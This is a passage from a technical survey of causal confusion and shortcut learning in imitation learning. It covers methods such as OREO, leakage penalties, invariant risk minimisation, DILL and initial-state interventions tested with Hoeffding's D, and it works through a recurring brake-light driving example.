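where f(sₜ) is the policy's own compressed version of the image. The remaining values are doubled to keep their overall scale the same, and nothing is hidden at deployment.

Park's group tested OREO on 27 Atari games with the previous action drawn on the screen, as in the experiments by de Haan and colleagues. A score of 0% means random play and 100% means human performance.

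| Method | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 73.2% | 44.1% |
| Ordinary dropout | 79.0% | 47.4% |
| Dropout of square blocks | 91.7% | 49.8% |
| OREO | 105.6% | 51.2% |

OREO beat cloning on 25 of the 27 games, but the median rose by only seven points. A few games with large gains therefore account for much of the improvement in the mean. In the CARLA driving simulator, with 150 demonstrations, OREO raised the success rate from 43% to 70% on routes with one turn and from 18% to 30% on routes with moving obstacles.

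These results are from 2021 and come from small networks, but the paper describes one shortcut that nobody had added on purpose. A cloned Pong policy played badly when the researchers covered the scoreboard. A policy trained with the scoreboard covered played well whether or not the scoreboard was visible.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that OREO does not infer cause and effect. It hides the ball as often as the scoreboard, which encourages the policy to use every object a little. This helps when the policy would otherwise rely on one irrelevant object and ignore the rest of the screen.

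### Penalising leaked information about the last action

A more targeted approach lets the policy see the history but tries to remove information about the expert's previous action from the policy's internal representation. Wen's group trained a second network to predict that action from the representation, and trained the policy to make the prediction fail. The second network also received the expert's current action, so the policy could keep information about the previous action that was also relevant to the current one.

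Seo, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Regularized Behavior Cloning for Blocking the Leakage of Past Action Information*, state the goal as a conditional independence:

Aᴵₜ ⊥⊥ Aᴱₜ₋₁ | Aᴱₜ

Here Aᴵ is the imitator's action and Aᴱ the expert's. Once the expert's current action is known, its previous action should tell us nothing more about what the imitator does. The loss adds a penalty to behaviour cloning:

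L = E[−log π(aₜ | φₜ)] + α · HSCIC(φₜ, aₜ₋₁ | aₜ)

φₜ is the policy's representation of the recent observations, and α sets the strength of the penalty. HSCIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt conditional independence criterion, measures how far two variables are from being independent given a third. A formula estimates it directly from a batch of data, so the method does not need a second network.

The brake light shows the expert's previous action exactly, so the 100 frames can illustrate the trade-off with a simpler measure of leakage. This measure is the difference between how often a rule brakes with the light on and how often it brakes with the light off. The difference is calculated separately for frames in which the expert brakes and frames in which the expert does not, then averaged, weighted by the number of frames in each group.

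| Rule | Error on the recording | Leakage | Best rule when α is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake if the light is on | 2% | 1.00 | Below 0.01 |
| Brake if the light is on and a pedestrian is present | 3% | 0.18 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Brake if a pedestrian is present | 5% | 0.05 | 0.16 to 2.9 |
| Never brake | 20% | 0 | Above 2.9 |

Only the third rule stops the car on the road. With a weak penalty, the policy still brakes only after the light comes on, and a strong penalty removes so much information that the policy never brakes. The error on the recording rises at every step down the table, so it can't be used to find where the useful range begins.

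Seo's group has the same difficulty. They tested the penalty on simulated robots and on lane-following in CARLA. The robot policies had no velocity readings and had to infer speed from two or four frames, while the CARLA policies received three frames. The scores range from 0 to 100.

| Task | Frames | Cloning | Wen's adversarial method | Seo's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 | 32.5 | 31.9 | 42.0 |
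| Walker | 2 | 53.0 | 63.1 | 79.8 |
| Half-cheetah | 2 | 74.1 | 78.2 | 86.4 |
| Ant | 2 | 56.3 | 51.1 | 59.6 |
| Ant | 4 | 64.4 | 57.7 | 64.6 |
| CARLA lane | 3 | 52.5 | 57.1 | 72.9 |

The penalty clearly helped on most tasks and made almost no difference on Ant with four frames. Training needs no rewards, but for the results in the table, Seo and colleagues used them for tuning, choosing α for each penalty by its score in the environment. They report that all the methods were sensitive to this choice and that finding the best α from recordings alone remains an open problem. The α with the least leakage did not always have the highest score.

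### Comparing recordings from different settings

The methods above require the designer to suspect a shortcut, or at least to hide objects at random. Demonstrations recorded in several settings can reveal a shortcut that nobody named in advance, as long as its relation to the expert's action differs between settings.

Suppose a designer records drivers in two cars. In car A, the light matches the driver's action in every frame. In car B, a loose wire reduces the match to 92% of frames. A pedestrian's presence matches the action in 95% of frames in both cars. Over all frames, the light is the better predictor, at 96%, but only its relation to braking changes between the cars.

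Invariant risk minimisation turns this difference into a penalty:

Σₑ Lᵉ(Φ) + λ‖∇w Lᵉ(w·Φ)‖², evaluated at w = 1

Each e is a setting, Φ is the prediction, and w multiplies Φ. If changing w slightly would lower the loss in any setting, the prediction could be better there, and the penalty is positive.

With braking coded as +1 and not braking as −1, the single multiplier for the light that minimizes squared error across both cars is 0.92, which is too small for car A and too large for car B. The slope of the error at that multiplier is −0.147 for car A and +0.147 for car B, so the penalty is positive. The best multiplier for the pedestrian is 0.90 in both cars, so its penalty is zero. If the policy can use only one of the two features, it uses the pedestrian instead of the light once the penalty weight λ exceeds about 1.7.

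The extra data are therefore recordings in which the shortcut works less well. If the light worked perfectly in every car, its penalty would also be zero, no matter how many cars the designer added.

*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) applies the penalty to GAIL's discriminator, which can itself use spurious features to distinguish the expert from the learner. Ovinnikov and Buhmann assume that the data come from different settings but argue that the settings need no labels. The two-car example does need labels, because the slopes cancel when the recordings are pooled.

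Their method also runs the policy in the environment, so it uses more than recordings. On a simulated four-legged robot, the penalty raised GAIL's return from 2,163 to 4,291, though both figures have spreads of more than 1,200. Gains elsewhere were less consistent, and in a simple navigation task with two discriminator updates per round, GAIL without the penalty beat every version with it. The robot benchmarks had no planted spurious feature, so the improvement may come from a more stable discriminator rather than from removing a spurious feature.

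### Where the expert looked

A recording can also contain a hint about what mattered to the expert. *Gaze Training by Modulated Dropout Improves Imitation Learning* (2019) used a driver's gaze to vary dropout across the image. On unfamiliar tracks in a driving simulator, the car's success rate at overtaking was 31.5% higher than with uniform dropout, and it travelled 55.2% further before its first infraction.

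GABRIL (2025) also relies on gaze. The spoken object names in CIVIL (2025) and the reasons attached to preferences in ReCouPLe (2026) serve a similar purpose, but the person has to state them. Gaze takes no extra effort once the eye-tracker is running, but it is less specific. A driver checking the speed looks at the dashboard, right next to the brake light, so gaze does not show which of the two the driver was reading.

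### Camera views in large robot models

Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models, which build on networks already trained on images and text. Their training data often come from many laboratories, each with its own tasks and camera positions, so a camera view can reveal which task the robot is supposed to do. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, address this with a method called DILL. It has two stages:

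1. Two encoders learn from short video clips that the researchers have altered, for example by changing the viewpoint, background or image quality. The task encoder learns to give the same clip similar codes under different alterations. The domain encoder learns to give different clips similar codes under the same alteration. A further loss discourages correlation between the two kinds of code.
2. The policy learns to predict the task code of the next few frames as well as the expert's action. Another loss discourages its representation of the present from correlating with the domain code.

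In a simulated experiment, the policies' training data showed one group of tasks only from the left and another only from the right, and the test swapped the views. "Shortcut degree" measures how often the robot carried out a task from the group shown from that view in training instead of the task it was instructed to do.

| Policy | Success with swapped views | Shortcut degree |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0 | 0.73 |
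| Predicts ordinary codes of future frames | 0 | 0.65 |
| Predicts task codes of future frames | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Full DILL | 0.58 | 0.05 |

Predicting the future did not help by itself, because an ordinary code also contains the viewpoint. On a real robot with swapped pairings of viewpoint and target colour, DILL raised success from 29.7% to 80.2%, and the shortcut disappeared. A version that used the current task code instead of the future one reached 83.3%, so removing the viewpoint mattered more in this test than predicting the future.

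DILL also does worse than OpenVLA-OFT under normal conditions, scoring 81.6% against 95.3%. On LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that alters the camera, lighting, background and sensor noise, DILL averaged 69.1%, compared with 57.7% for OpenVLA-OFT, the next best model in the comparison. DILL was far better with a moved camera (68.4% against 10.4%) but worse with a changed background (70.0% against 93.6%). The base model averaged only 38.2% when trained on the same altered data without DILL's additional losses, so the variety of images does not explain the gain.

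DILL needs no rewards or expert queries, but the designer has to decide which visual changes are irrelevant. Kim and colleagues note that a background can be irrelevant in one task and important in another. The encoders were trained on 157,661 trajectories, and changing a clip's viewpoint required a simulator that could re-render the scene. DILL also does not cover shortcuts based on object layouts, starting positions, the wording of instructions or a demonstrator's style.

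### Do current policies still copy?

Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, built a driving benchmark to test whether a planner only extends its recent motion. They took 3,888 scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, kept the first second of driving, and added new destinations that required a different turn or lane. This produced about 9,096 scenarios. A planner that does this should fail when the destination changes.

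MTR, a transformer trained by imitation, reached the destination in 51.0% of the original scenarios and 20.6% of the full set. Much of that drop has a simpler explanation than copying, because this version followed the most probable of MTR's six proposed paths without considering the destination. If the full set includes the original scenarios, completing the same 51% of those and none of the new ones would give 21.8%. Zhou and colleagues recognise that this comparison is unfair, so they also tested a version that follows whichever path ends nearest the destination, which reached 30.8%. Even this figure reflects other problems besides copying, such as rare manoeuvres and the lack of a suitable path among the six.

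One remedy combines MTR's features with reinforcement learning, so it needs a reward and a simulator. Completion rose to 49.6%, but collisions increased from 15.6% to 22.3% and road departures from 8.9% to 26.8%. The imitation planner had often failed by getting stuck instead.

Some other current policies rely too much on past actions, and others too little. Lee's cloned drone policy (2026) mostly repeated its last command, which it received directly as an input. Torne and colleagues found that diffusion policies made too little use of past actions. Their remedy trains the policy to predict past actions as well as future ones, whereas a leakage penalty would remove information about past actions. A designer therefore has to find out which problem a policy has before choosing a remedy. Replacing one input at a time, as Lee did, is a direct way to check and needs only recordings.

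### Remedies that do not transfer

A policy that relies less on one shortcut does not necessarily rely on the causes. When Lee hid the drone's last command, the policy used the drone's measured velocity instead. A leakage penalty on the last action might block both shortcuts, but it would not affect a camera viewpoint, and DILL's encoders would not remove a past action.

Guo and colleagues report that no remedy designed for one form of causal confusion has been shown to work on another. Comparisons by Seo's group suggest that a remedy can fail even on the shortcut it was designed for. RAP, a 2022 method for preventing copying, scored 15.8 on Walker with two frames, compared with 53.0 for plain cloning. On the CARLA task, RAP scored 25.3 and cloning scored 52.5. Wen's adversarial method improved on cloning in only five of the nine settings.

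### Can more recordings replace these remedies?

Recordings can omit variables that affect how people drive, which is the main argument against relying only on a larger network and more varied recordings. Suppose drivers in one country flash their headlights to warn oncoming drivers of a hazard, and those who see the flash slow down 90% of the time. In another country the flash is a greeting, and they slow down 20% of the time. If half the recorded flashes come from each country and nothing in the recordings distinguishes the two countries, the best prediction is that drivers slow down 55% of the time, which is wrong in both. More recordings in the same proportions only make the 55% estimate more precise.

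A large model might avoid this by recognising the country from road signs or number plates. The argument therefore holds only for hidden variables that leave no usable trace in the rest of the input. A bigger model may find traces that a smaller one misses, but it cannot recover information that isn't in the recording.

Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, argue that a model trained only on recordings may learn how to experiment, then use that skill when it can act. For example, recordings might show a person trying several switches one at a time and then using the one that opens a door. A model that learns this procedure can apply it to a new set of switches without having seen which one works. Explanations in the training data make such strategies easier to learn.

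This shows that causal learning is possible with passive training, but not that ordinary demonstrations are enough for it. A driver who already knows what the brake light means has no reason to test it, so a driving dataset is unlikely to contain such a test. Lampinen and colleagues say that confounding remains a challenge for passive learners and that active learning can be much more effective. They also leave open whether the strategies would emerge without the simplifying assumptions of their experiments.

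Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*. They trained policies to play three-dimensional video games from recordings of human play, and released more than 8,300 hours of these recordings. In a toy problem, they found that for some types of causal reasoning, more data and deeper networks made policies more causal. They found a similar pattern in game-playing models of up to 1.2 billion parameters as they increased model size and training time.

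Results from general-purpose models also suggest that some visual shortcuts become less of a problem with scale. Guo and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, with prompting alone, reached 99.6% on selected LIBERO-Plus tasks. Because of that selection, the figure is not directly comparable with DILL's 69.1%. The result also does not separate the effect of more data from that of a larger model or other training.

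The brake-light example suggests one way that scale could help. A larger network that also tracks how long the pedestrian has been present or gone can match the driver in every frame, while the light rule still makes two errors per drive, so each additional drive adds evidence for the pedestrian rule. This works only because the light lags one frame behind the pedal. If the light changed in the same frame, both rules would fit every recording perfectly, and more drives would not favour either one.

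## Setting the initial state and testing for independence

A designer who can still choose how new demonstrations start has another way to separate the brake light from the pedestrian. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, randomize the starting state of each demonstration, then test which features are statistically independent of that starting state. The tests produce a mask and require no expert queries during training, no rewards and no causal graph from an engineer. The method covers only spurious features that the learner can observe, not hidden confounders.

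### A coin flip for the pedestrian

Suppose each demonstration begins when the expert takes over a moving car. Half of the takeovers happen on busy streets and half on quiet ones, but the recording does not show which. On a busy street, there is an 80% chance that a pedestrian is in the road in frame 1 and, separately, an 80% chance that the brake light is still on from the previous driver's braking. On a quiet street, both chances are 20%. The expert reacts with its usual three-frame delay, so it brakes in frame 4 if there is a pedestrian in frame 1.

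The designer then records a second set of demonstrations in a simulator, flipping a coin to decide whether each one starts with a pedestrian in the road.

| | Pedestrian in frame 1 | No pedestrian in frame 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Light on in frame 1, ordinary starts | 68% | 32% |
| Light on in frame 1, coin-flip starts | 50% | 50% |
| Expert brakes in frame 4, either kind of start | 100% | 0% |

With ordinary starts, the pedestrian's presence is associated with both the light and the braking, so the light could be part of the reason for the braking, and the algorithm keeps it. But the pedestrian and the light are associated only because both depend on the type of street, a hidden variable that affects the whole scene. When a coin flip decides whether there is a pedestrian, the type of street no longer affects it. The light is then equally common with and without a pedestrian, so the algorithm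 masks it. The camera's view of the pedestrian is still associated with both the coin flip and the braking, so the algorithm keeps it.

Even with the coin flip, a policy that sees the light can still learn to follow it, because from frame 5 onwards the light shows the expert's own braking again. The mask prevents this in every frame.

### The potential-cause test

Pfrommer and colleagues assume a causal graph with a known general shape. A hidden seed W influences the first state and may also influence the first observation directly. The state influences the observation, which influences the expert's actions. The designer need not know which features have an arrow to the actions.

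Let Sᵢ be one state variable in the first frame, such as whether a pedestrian is present, and let Oⱼ be one feature of the first observation. Oⱼ is a "potential cause" of an action A if at least one state variable Sᵢ meets both conditions:

- Sᵢ and Oⱼ are dependent.
- Sᵢ and A are dependent.

The algorithm masks Oⱼ if it is not a potential cause of any action in the first H steps. The reasoning behind this rests on four assumptions:

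- The same features influence the expert at every step, so a mask from the first frame is valid for the whole run.
- Every feature that influences the expert depends directly on at least one of the listed state variables.
- The expert responds to what it sees within H steps, which the paper calls the reaction horizon.
- The variables are continuous and have a probability density, even after an intervention.

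The variables in the car example are all yes-or-no, which violates the last assumption, so the example compares frequencies directly. The choice of H also matters. With H = 3, the test would cover only frames 1 to 3, in which the expert never brakes. Nothing would then be associated with braking, and the algorithm would mask the pedestrian along with the light.

The test has to use the first frame because almost any two variables in a later frame have a common cause in earlier frames. In frame 5, for example, the light depends on the braking in frame 4, which depends on the pedestrian in frame 1. The designer can remove such common causes only at the start.

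The initial state resembles an instrument, but it does not meet the condition that an instrument affects the action only through the feature under test. Suppose the dashboard also has a collision-warning lamp that lights up for pedestrians, and the expert never looks at it. The coin flip affects both the lamp and, through the expert's view of the road, the braking. An instrumental-variable calculation would wrongly attribute the braking to the lamp. The weaker conclusion that the lamp might be a cause is still valid, so the algorithm keeps the lamp.

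The method therefore leaves some spurious features in place. The lamp is less dangerous than the brake light because, as long as it works, it keeps responding to pedestrians after the learner takes over. The car's speed is a harder case. The algorithm keeps speed because it is a state variable that affects what the expert does, even though it produces the inertia problem that Guo and colleagues describe.

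### Hoeffding's D and the threshold

For continuous variables, the algorithm measures dependence with a statistic that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948:

D = ∫ (F(x, y) − F_X(x)F_Y(y))² dF(x, y)

F(x, y) is the probability that X is at most x and Y is at most y. F_X and F_Y are the corresponding probabilities for each variable alone. If X and Y are independent, F is the product of F_X and F_Y, and D is zero.

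To estimate D, one can plot each run as a point and, for each point, count how many others lie to its upper left (a), upper right (b), lower left (c) and lower right (d). If the variables are independent, ad and bc are about equal. *independence* (Even-Zohar, 2020) describes a close variant of Hoeffding's estimate that averages (ad − bc)² over all n points and divides by n⁴. In 1,000 runs with a perfect rising relationship, the middle point has about 500 others to its lower left, 500 to its upper right and none elsewhere, so its term is about 0.0625. The average over all points is 1/30, which is the maximum. Pfrommer and colleagues use a scale on which this maximum is 1.

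Each run supplies only one pair of values per test, such as the pole's angle in frame 1 and the force in frame 3. A thousand pairs therefore require a thousand demonstrations, however long each one is. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Calculate D for every state variable paired with every feature in the first frame.
2. Calculate D for every state variable paired with every component of the expert's action in the first H steps.
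3. Count a pair as dependent if its D is above a threshold γ.
4. Mask each feature for which no state variable passes both tests.

The running time is O(d_S(d_O + H·d_A)N log N), where N is the number of runs and d_S, d_O and d_A are the numbers of state variables, features and action components. CartPole, the paper's balancing task, has four state variables, three features, one action component and H = 3, so it needs 4 × (3 + 3) = 24 tests. Each test takes milliseconds for 1,000 runs, so testing takes negligible computation compared with training a policy.

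Pfrommer and colleagues introduced the threshold γ because no encoder separates features perfectly. Even with a perfect encoder, chance would often push the estimate for independent variables slightly above zero. They used γ = 0.001 on CartPole. Under the limiting distribution that Even-Zohar gives, the estimate for two independent variables over 1,000 runs has a standard deviation of about 0.0005, and between 4% and 5% of independent pairs exceed γ. If all four state variables affect the force, a nuisance feature has four chances to exceed γ, so the algorithm would keep it by accident about one time in six.

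More runs reduce these accidents, but a fixed threshold will still drop features with a real but very weak connection to the state. For two normally distributed variables with a weak correlation ρ, D is about 0.25ρ² on this scale, so any correlation below roughly 0.06 counts as independence.

Hoeffding's D can also miss strong dependence when the variables have no joint density. *A consistent test of independence based on a sign covariance* (2010) repeats an example in which D is zero even though one yes-or-no variable is always the opposite of the other. Even-Zohar gives two alternatives that detect every form of dependence between continuous variables, with or without a joint density, and take about as little computing time as D. A designer could use either one without changing the rest of the algorithm. For yes-or-no features, comparing frequencies is enough.

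### What the theorems guarantee

The most harmful mistake is to hide a feature the expert uses. Theorem 1 states that, as the number of runs grows, the algorithm almost surely keeps every feature that influences the expert's actions. Besides the four assumptions, the theorem requires faithfulness, a starting distribution with non-zero density at every state, and probabilities that change continuously with the hidden seed.

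The proof starts from a feature that influences the expert and assumes that some state variable influences that feature. For any single value of the seed, faithfulness then implies that changing this state variable changes the distribution of the feature. But the algorithm uses a mixture of many seeds, and the changes could cancel out. For example, a higher value of the state variable might raise the feature under some seeds and lower it under others, with an average effect of exactly zero.

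Pfrommer and colleagues show that a small change in the distribution of W breaks such a cancellation. They take W to be uniform between a and b. If the effects cancel exactly for one value of b, raising b slightly adds a few seeds whose effects are not cancelled. The cancellation can therefore occur only at isolated values of b, which have probability zero. The same argument applies to the state variable and the action, so both tests detect dependence given enough runs, if they can detect even very weak dependence. With a fixed γ above zero, they cannot.

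The test also misses causes that act only in combination, which is a more serious gap. Suppose a robot turns towards a target, and the expert looks only at the angle between the robot's heading and the target's direction. The designer draws both directions uniformly from the full circle. For any given heading or any given target direction, every angle is equally likely, so the angle is independent of each state variable taken alone. The algorithm therefore masks the only feature the expert uses, and more data would not help.

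The proof does not account for this because it varies one state variable while the others follow the seed, whereas the real intervention randomises them all. In this example the intervention can even create the problem, since ordinary starts might have favoured some directions. Drawing the target's direction unevenly would make the angle depend on the heading again.

*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) studies relations of this type. In its simplest case, a variable noisily records whether two fair coins landed differently, so it is independent of each coin but not of the two together. The paper proposes testing pairs of variables jointly, which would add 15 pairs for six state variables. Hoeffding's D measures dependence only between two single variables, so the designer would need another measure for these tests.

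Theorem 2 states that if the algorithm correctly masks a feature with ordinary starts, it also masks that feature with randomised ones. This is because randomising the starts only deletes arrows from the graph. Deleting an arrow cannot open a new path between two variables, so variables that were independent before remain independent.

This argument holds only if the designer draws the state variables independently. A non-zero density alone does not ensure this. Suppose the height of the sun affects the brightness of the image but not the driving. If the designer places pedestrians mostly in sunny scenes, brightness becomes associated with pedestrians, and so with braking. The algorithm then keeps a feature it would otherwise have masked.

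Proposition 3 describes a case in which randomising the initial state lets the algorithm mask a feature it would otherwise keep. Only the seed influences this feature in the first frame, and the same seed also influences a state variable that affects the expert. With ordinary starts, the seed connects the feature to that state variable, so the algorithm keeps the feature. Randomised starts remove the connection, so the algorithm masks it. The brake light in the coin-flip example is such a feature.

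### Noise-free simulators

In many simulators, including the one for CartPole, the starting state determines everything that follows. The physics has no random element, and the expert is a program that calculates the best force for each state. This determinism conflicts with the theorem's assumptions in three ways.

The first conflict is that the expert's force has no density once all the state variables are fixed, because it then has only one possible value. The second is that the distributions don't change continuously with the seed. The proof measures differences between distributions by their L1 distance, and two distributions that each put all their probability on a different value are at distance 2 whether those values differ by 0.001 or by 10. A tiny change in the seed that shifts a variable at all therefore produces an L1 distance of 2.

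Faithfulness also fails if the seed completely determines the starting state, as a random seed in a computer program normally does. Once the seed is known, the starting state gives no further information about the observation. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) describes this case in general terms. But the proof of Theorem 1 requires the starting state and the observation to be dependent for each value of the seed.

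The theorem therefore does not strictly cover the paper's simulations. This probably does little harm in practice, because the algorithm, unlike the passive test on MountainCar, holds nothing constant. It compares two variables over many runs in which the other state variables also vary, which usually spreads the pairs of values out enough for Hoeffding's test. Adding a little random noise to the simulator would remove most of the conflict.

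Experts that are feedback controllers can also violate faithfulness by cancelling disturbances. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulates a controller whose input and output have a correlation of 0.002. Widely spread initial states should help, because they place the system far from its target before the controller has had time to correct it.

### CartPole and Reacher

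Pfrommer and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, each with a planted cue that shows the expert's previous action.

| | CartPole | Reacher |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Keep a pole upright on a moving cart | Move the tip of a two-joint arm to a target dot |
| Planted cue | A square whose colour shows the last force | A red dot whose position shows the last two torques |
| State variables | 4 | 6 |
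| Random runs for training the encoder | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Expert runs | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Steps per expert run | 100 | 200 |
| Features from the encoder | 3 | 12 |

The learner receives only 64 × 64 pixel images. A β-VAE, the type of encoder that de Haan and colleagues used for Atari, turns each image into separate features. After the tests, the system sets the masked features to zero and decodes the rest into an image. The policy receives the two latest decoded images.

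On CartPole, the first two features were mixtures of the cart's position and the pole's angle, and the third represented the colour of the square. The third feature had a D below 0.001 with every state variable, so the algorithm correctly masked only that feature.

The researchers compared the masked policy with plain behaviour cloning and with a manually masked policy, for which a person had covered the cue with a white square. They trained each version five times and regularly tested it on 25 runs. The masked policy clearly outperformed plain cloning on both tasks. It nearly matched the manually masked policy on CartPole but fell short of it on Reacher.

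Pfrommer and colleagues attribute the gap to imperfect separation of the features. The policy also works from reconstructed images, so lost detail could contribute to the gap if the manually masked policy used the original images.

Reacher may also have the same kind of problem as the robot that turns towards a target. The arm lies flat, so gravity does not affect which torques are right, and rotating the arm and the target together does not change them. If the targets are evenly spread around the base, the torques are independent of the first joint's angle on its own. An encoder that perfectly isolated this angle would therefore lead the algorithm to mask it, although the expert needs it. Mixing it with the second joint's angle could prevent this. The paper's results do not distinguish between these explanations, but better encoders alone may not close the gap.

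The experiments support using independence tests to find a planted cue. They provide almost no evidence about whether setting the initial state helps, because the paper reports no run with ordinary starts. Such a comparison might not have shown a difference anyway, because the researchers gave the cue a random value in the first frame, where there is no previous action to display. That value is independent of the starting state whether or not they randomise the state. A proper test would need a cue that shares a hidden cause with the starting state, as the brake light does with the pedestrian on busy streets.

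### What the designer has to supply

The method requires a list of the state variables that matter and their true values at the start of each run, though not a complete causal graph. In Reacher, the list includes the target's position. If the researchers had recorded only the arm's joints, the target dot would have been independent of every listed variable, and the algorithm would have masked it, leaving the arm with no information about where to go. In the driving example, an engineer who lists the car's position and speed but forgets pedestrians gets a policy with pedestrians masked from its input. Writing the list therefore takes some of the same knowledge as drawing a causal graph, and an omission can be just as harmful.

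The designer also has to set those variables, which means recording new demonstrations. An old dataset with ordinary initial states can still be tested, but without the benefit described in Proposition 3. At the rate in *Zetta-RSR*, people would take about 107 hours to give 1,000 demonstrations and about 213 hours to give 2,000. If the designer was going to record that many anyway, the only extra work is arranging the initial states.

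Asking an expert to act from a state the designer has chosen is also very close to an expert query, since the expert shows what it would do in a given situation. The tests use only the first H steps of each run, so a designer with an adequate old dataset could collect 1,000 new runs of three steps each, use them to find the mask, and train the policy on the old data. These short runs do not depend on the learner, unlike the queries in DAgger or in the search by de Haan and colleagues, so the expert can complete them all before training begins. But the search used fewer than 20 queries on MountainCar, far fewer than the 1,000 runs here.

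Some starts are also unsafe or hard to arrange. The theorem requires a non-zero density over every possible state, which for a car includes driving at full speed with a pedestrian two metres ahead. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, note that even scenes and camera viewpoints are difficult to vary much between runs. They studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot runs from many datasets. In a simulated scene, they instructed three policies trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task that occurs only in a different dataset within the collection.

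Xing and colleagues calculate how strongly such a collection links the task to irrelevant factors like the viewpoint. For two datasets with no tasks or viewpoints in common, their measure is 4/(C + 4), where C is the total variety, in bits, of tasks and viewpoints within each dataset, summed over both. The measure is 1, a complete link, when each dataset has one task and one viewpoint (C = 0), and it falls to one third when each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints (C = 8).

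They advise varying the factors independently during collection, much as the coin flip does. For a viewpoint that stays the same throughout a run, this removes the false correlation from every frame, so the designer may not need a mask. Masking is more useful for cues such as the brake light, whose correlation with the expert's action returns as soon as the expert acts.

Finally, the method depends on an encoder that separates the cue from the features that matter. If one feature mixes the colour of the square with the angle of the pole, that feature depends on the state, so the algorithm keeps it, including the colour. Raising γ until the algorithm masks the feature would also remove the information about the angle. CartPole and Reacher have plain images with few moving parts, whereas *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* describes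 such separation as hard to achieve in robot manipulation.

### Randomising actions instead of starts

The published evidence for the masking algorithm appears to come only from these two tasks. A related method, Interventional Boundary Discovery (IBD), has been tested on harder tasks, but it is for reinforcement learning and has a different goal. In *Discovering What You Can Control*, Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026) use IBD to look for the features that an agent's actions can affect.

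IBD records 80 runs with simple wave-like actions and 80 with random actions. For each feature, it measures how much the feature typically changes over 1, 5 and 10 steps, then uses a statistical test to compare the two sets of runs. A feature that the actions cannot affect behaves the same way in both sets. After correcting for the number of tests, IBD masks every feature that shows no significant difference. The 160 runs total 32,000 simulated steps.

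The researchers added up to 100 distracting features to simulated control tasks. Some of these features imitated real sensor readings or drifted during the run. The table gives average returns over five training runs for some of the tasks.

| Task and level of distraction | All features | Features chosen by mutual information | IBD's mask | Correct mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, easy | 857 | 705 | 854 | 785 |
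| Cheetah, hard | 63 | 33 | 436 | 472 |
| Reacher, hard | 8 | 13 | 907 | 925 |
| Finger spin, medium | 365 | 1 | 587 | 775 |

The mutual information column gives results for choosing features by how much information they carry about the agent's recorded actions. This method worked poorly in the harder settings, as it had for de Haan and colleagues on MountainCar. IBD matched the return of the correct mask in 11 of 12 settings, although masking sometimes made no difference when there were few distractions. These results show that simple tests on randomised runs can find a good mask among many more features than CartPole and Reacher have.

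But IBD would give the wrong answer in the brake-light example. It would keep the brake light because the agent's pedal controls it. It would mask the pedestrian because the car's actions in a short random drive are unlikely to change whether a pedestrian steps into the road. An imitator needs to know what influences the expert, and randomising the agent's own actions does not reveal that.
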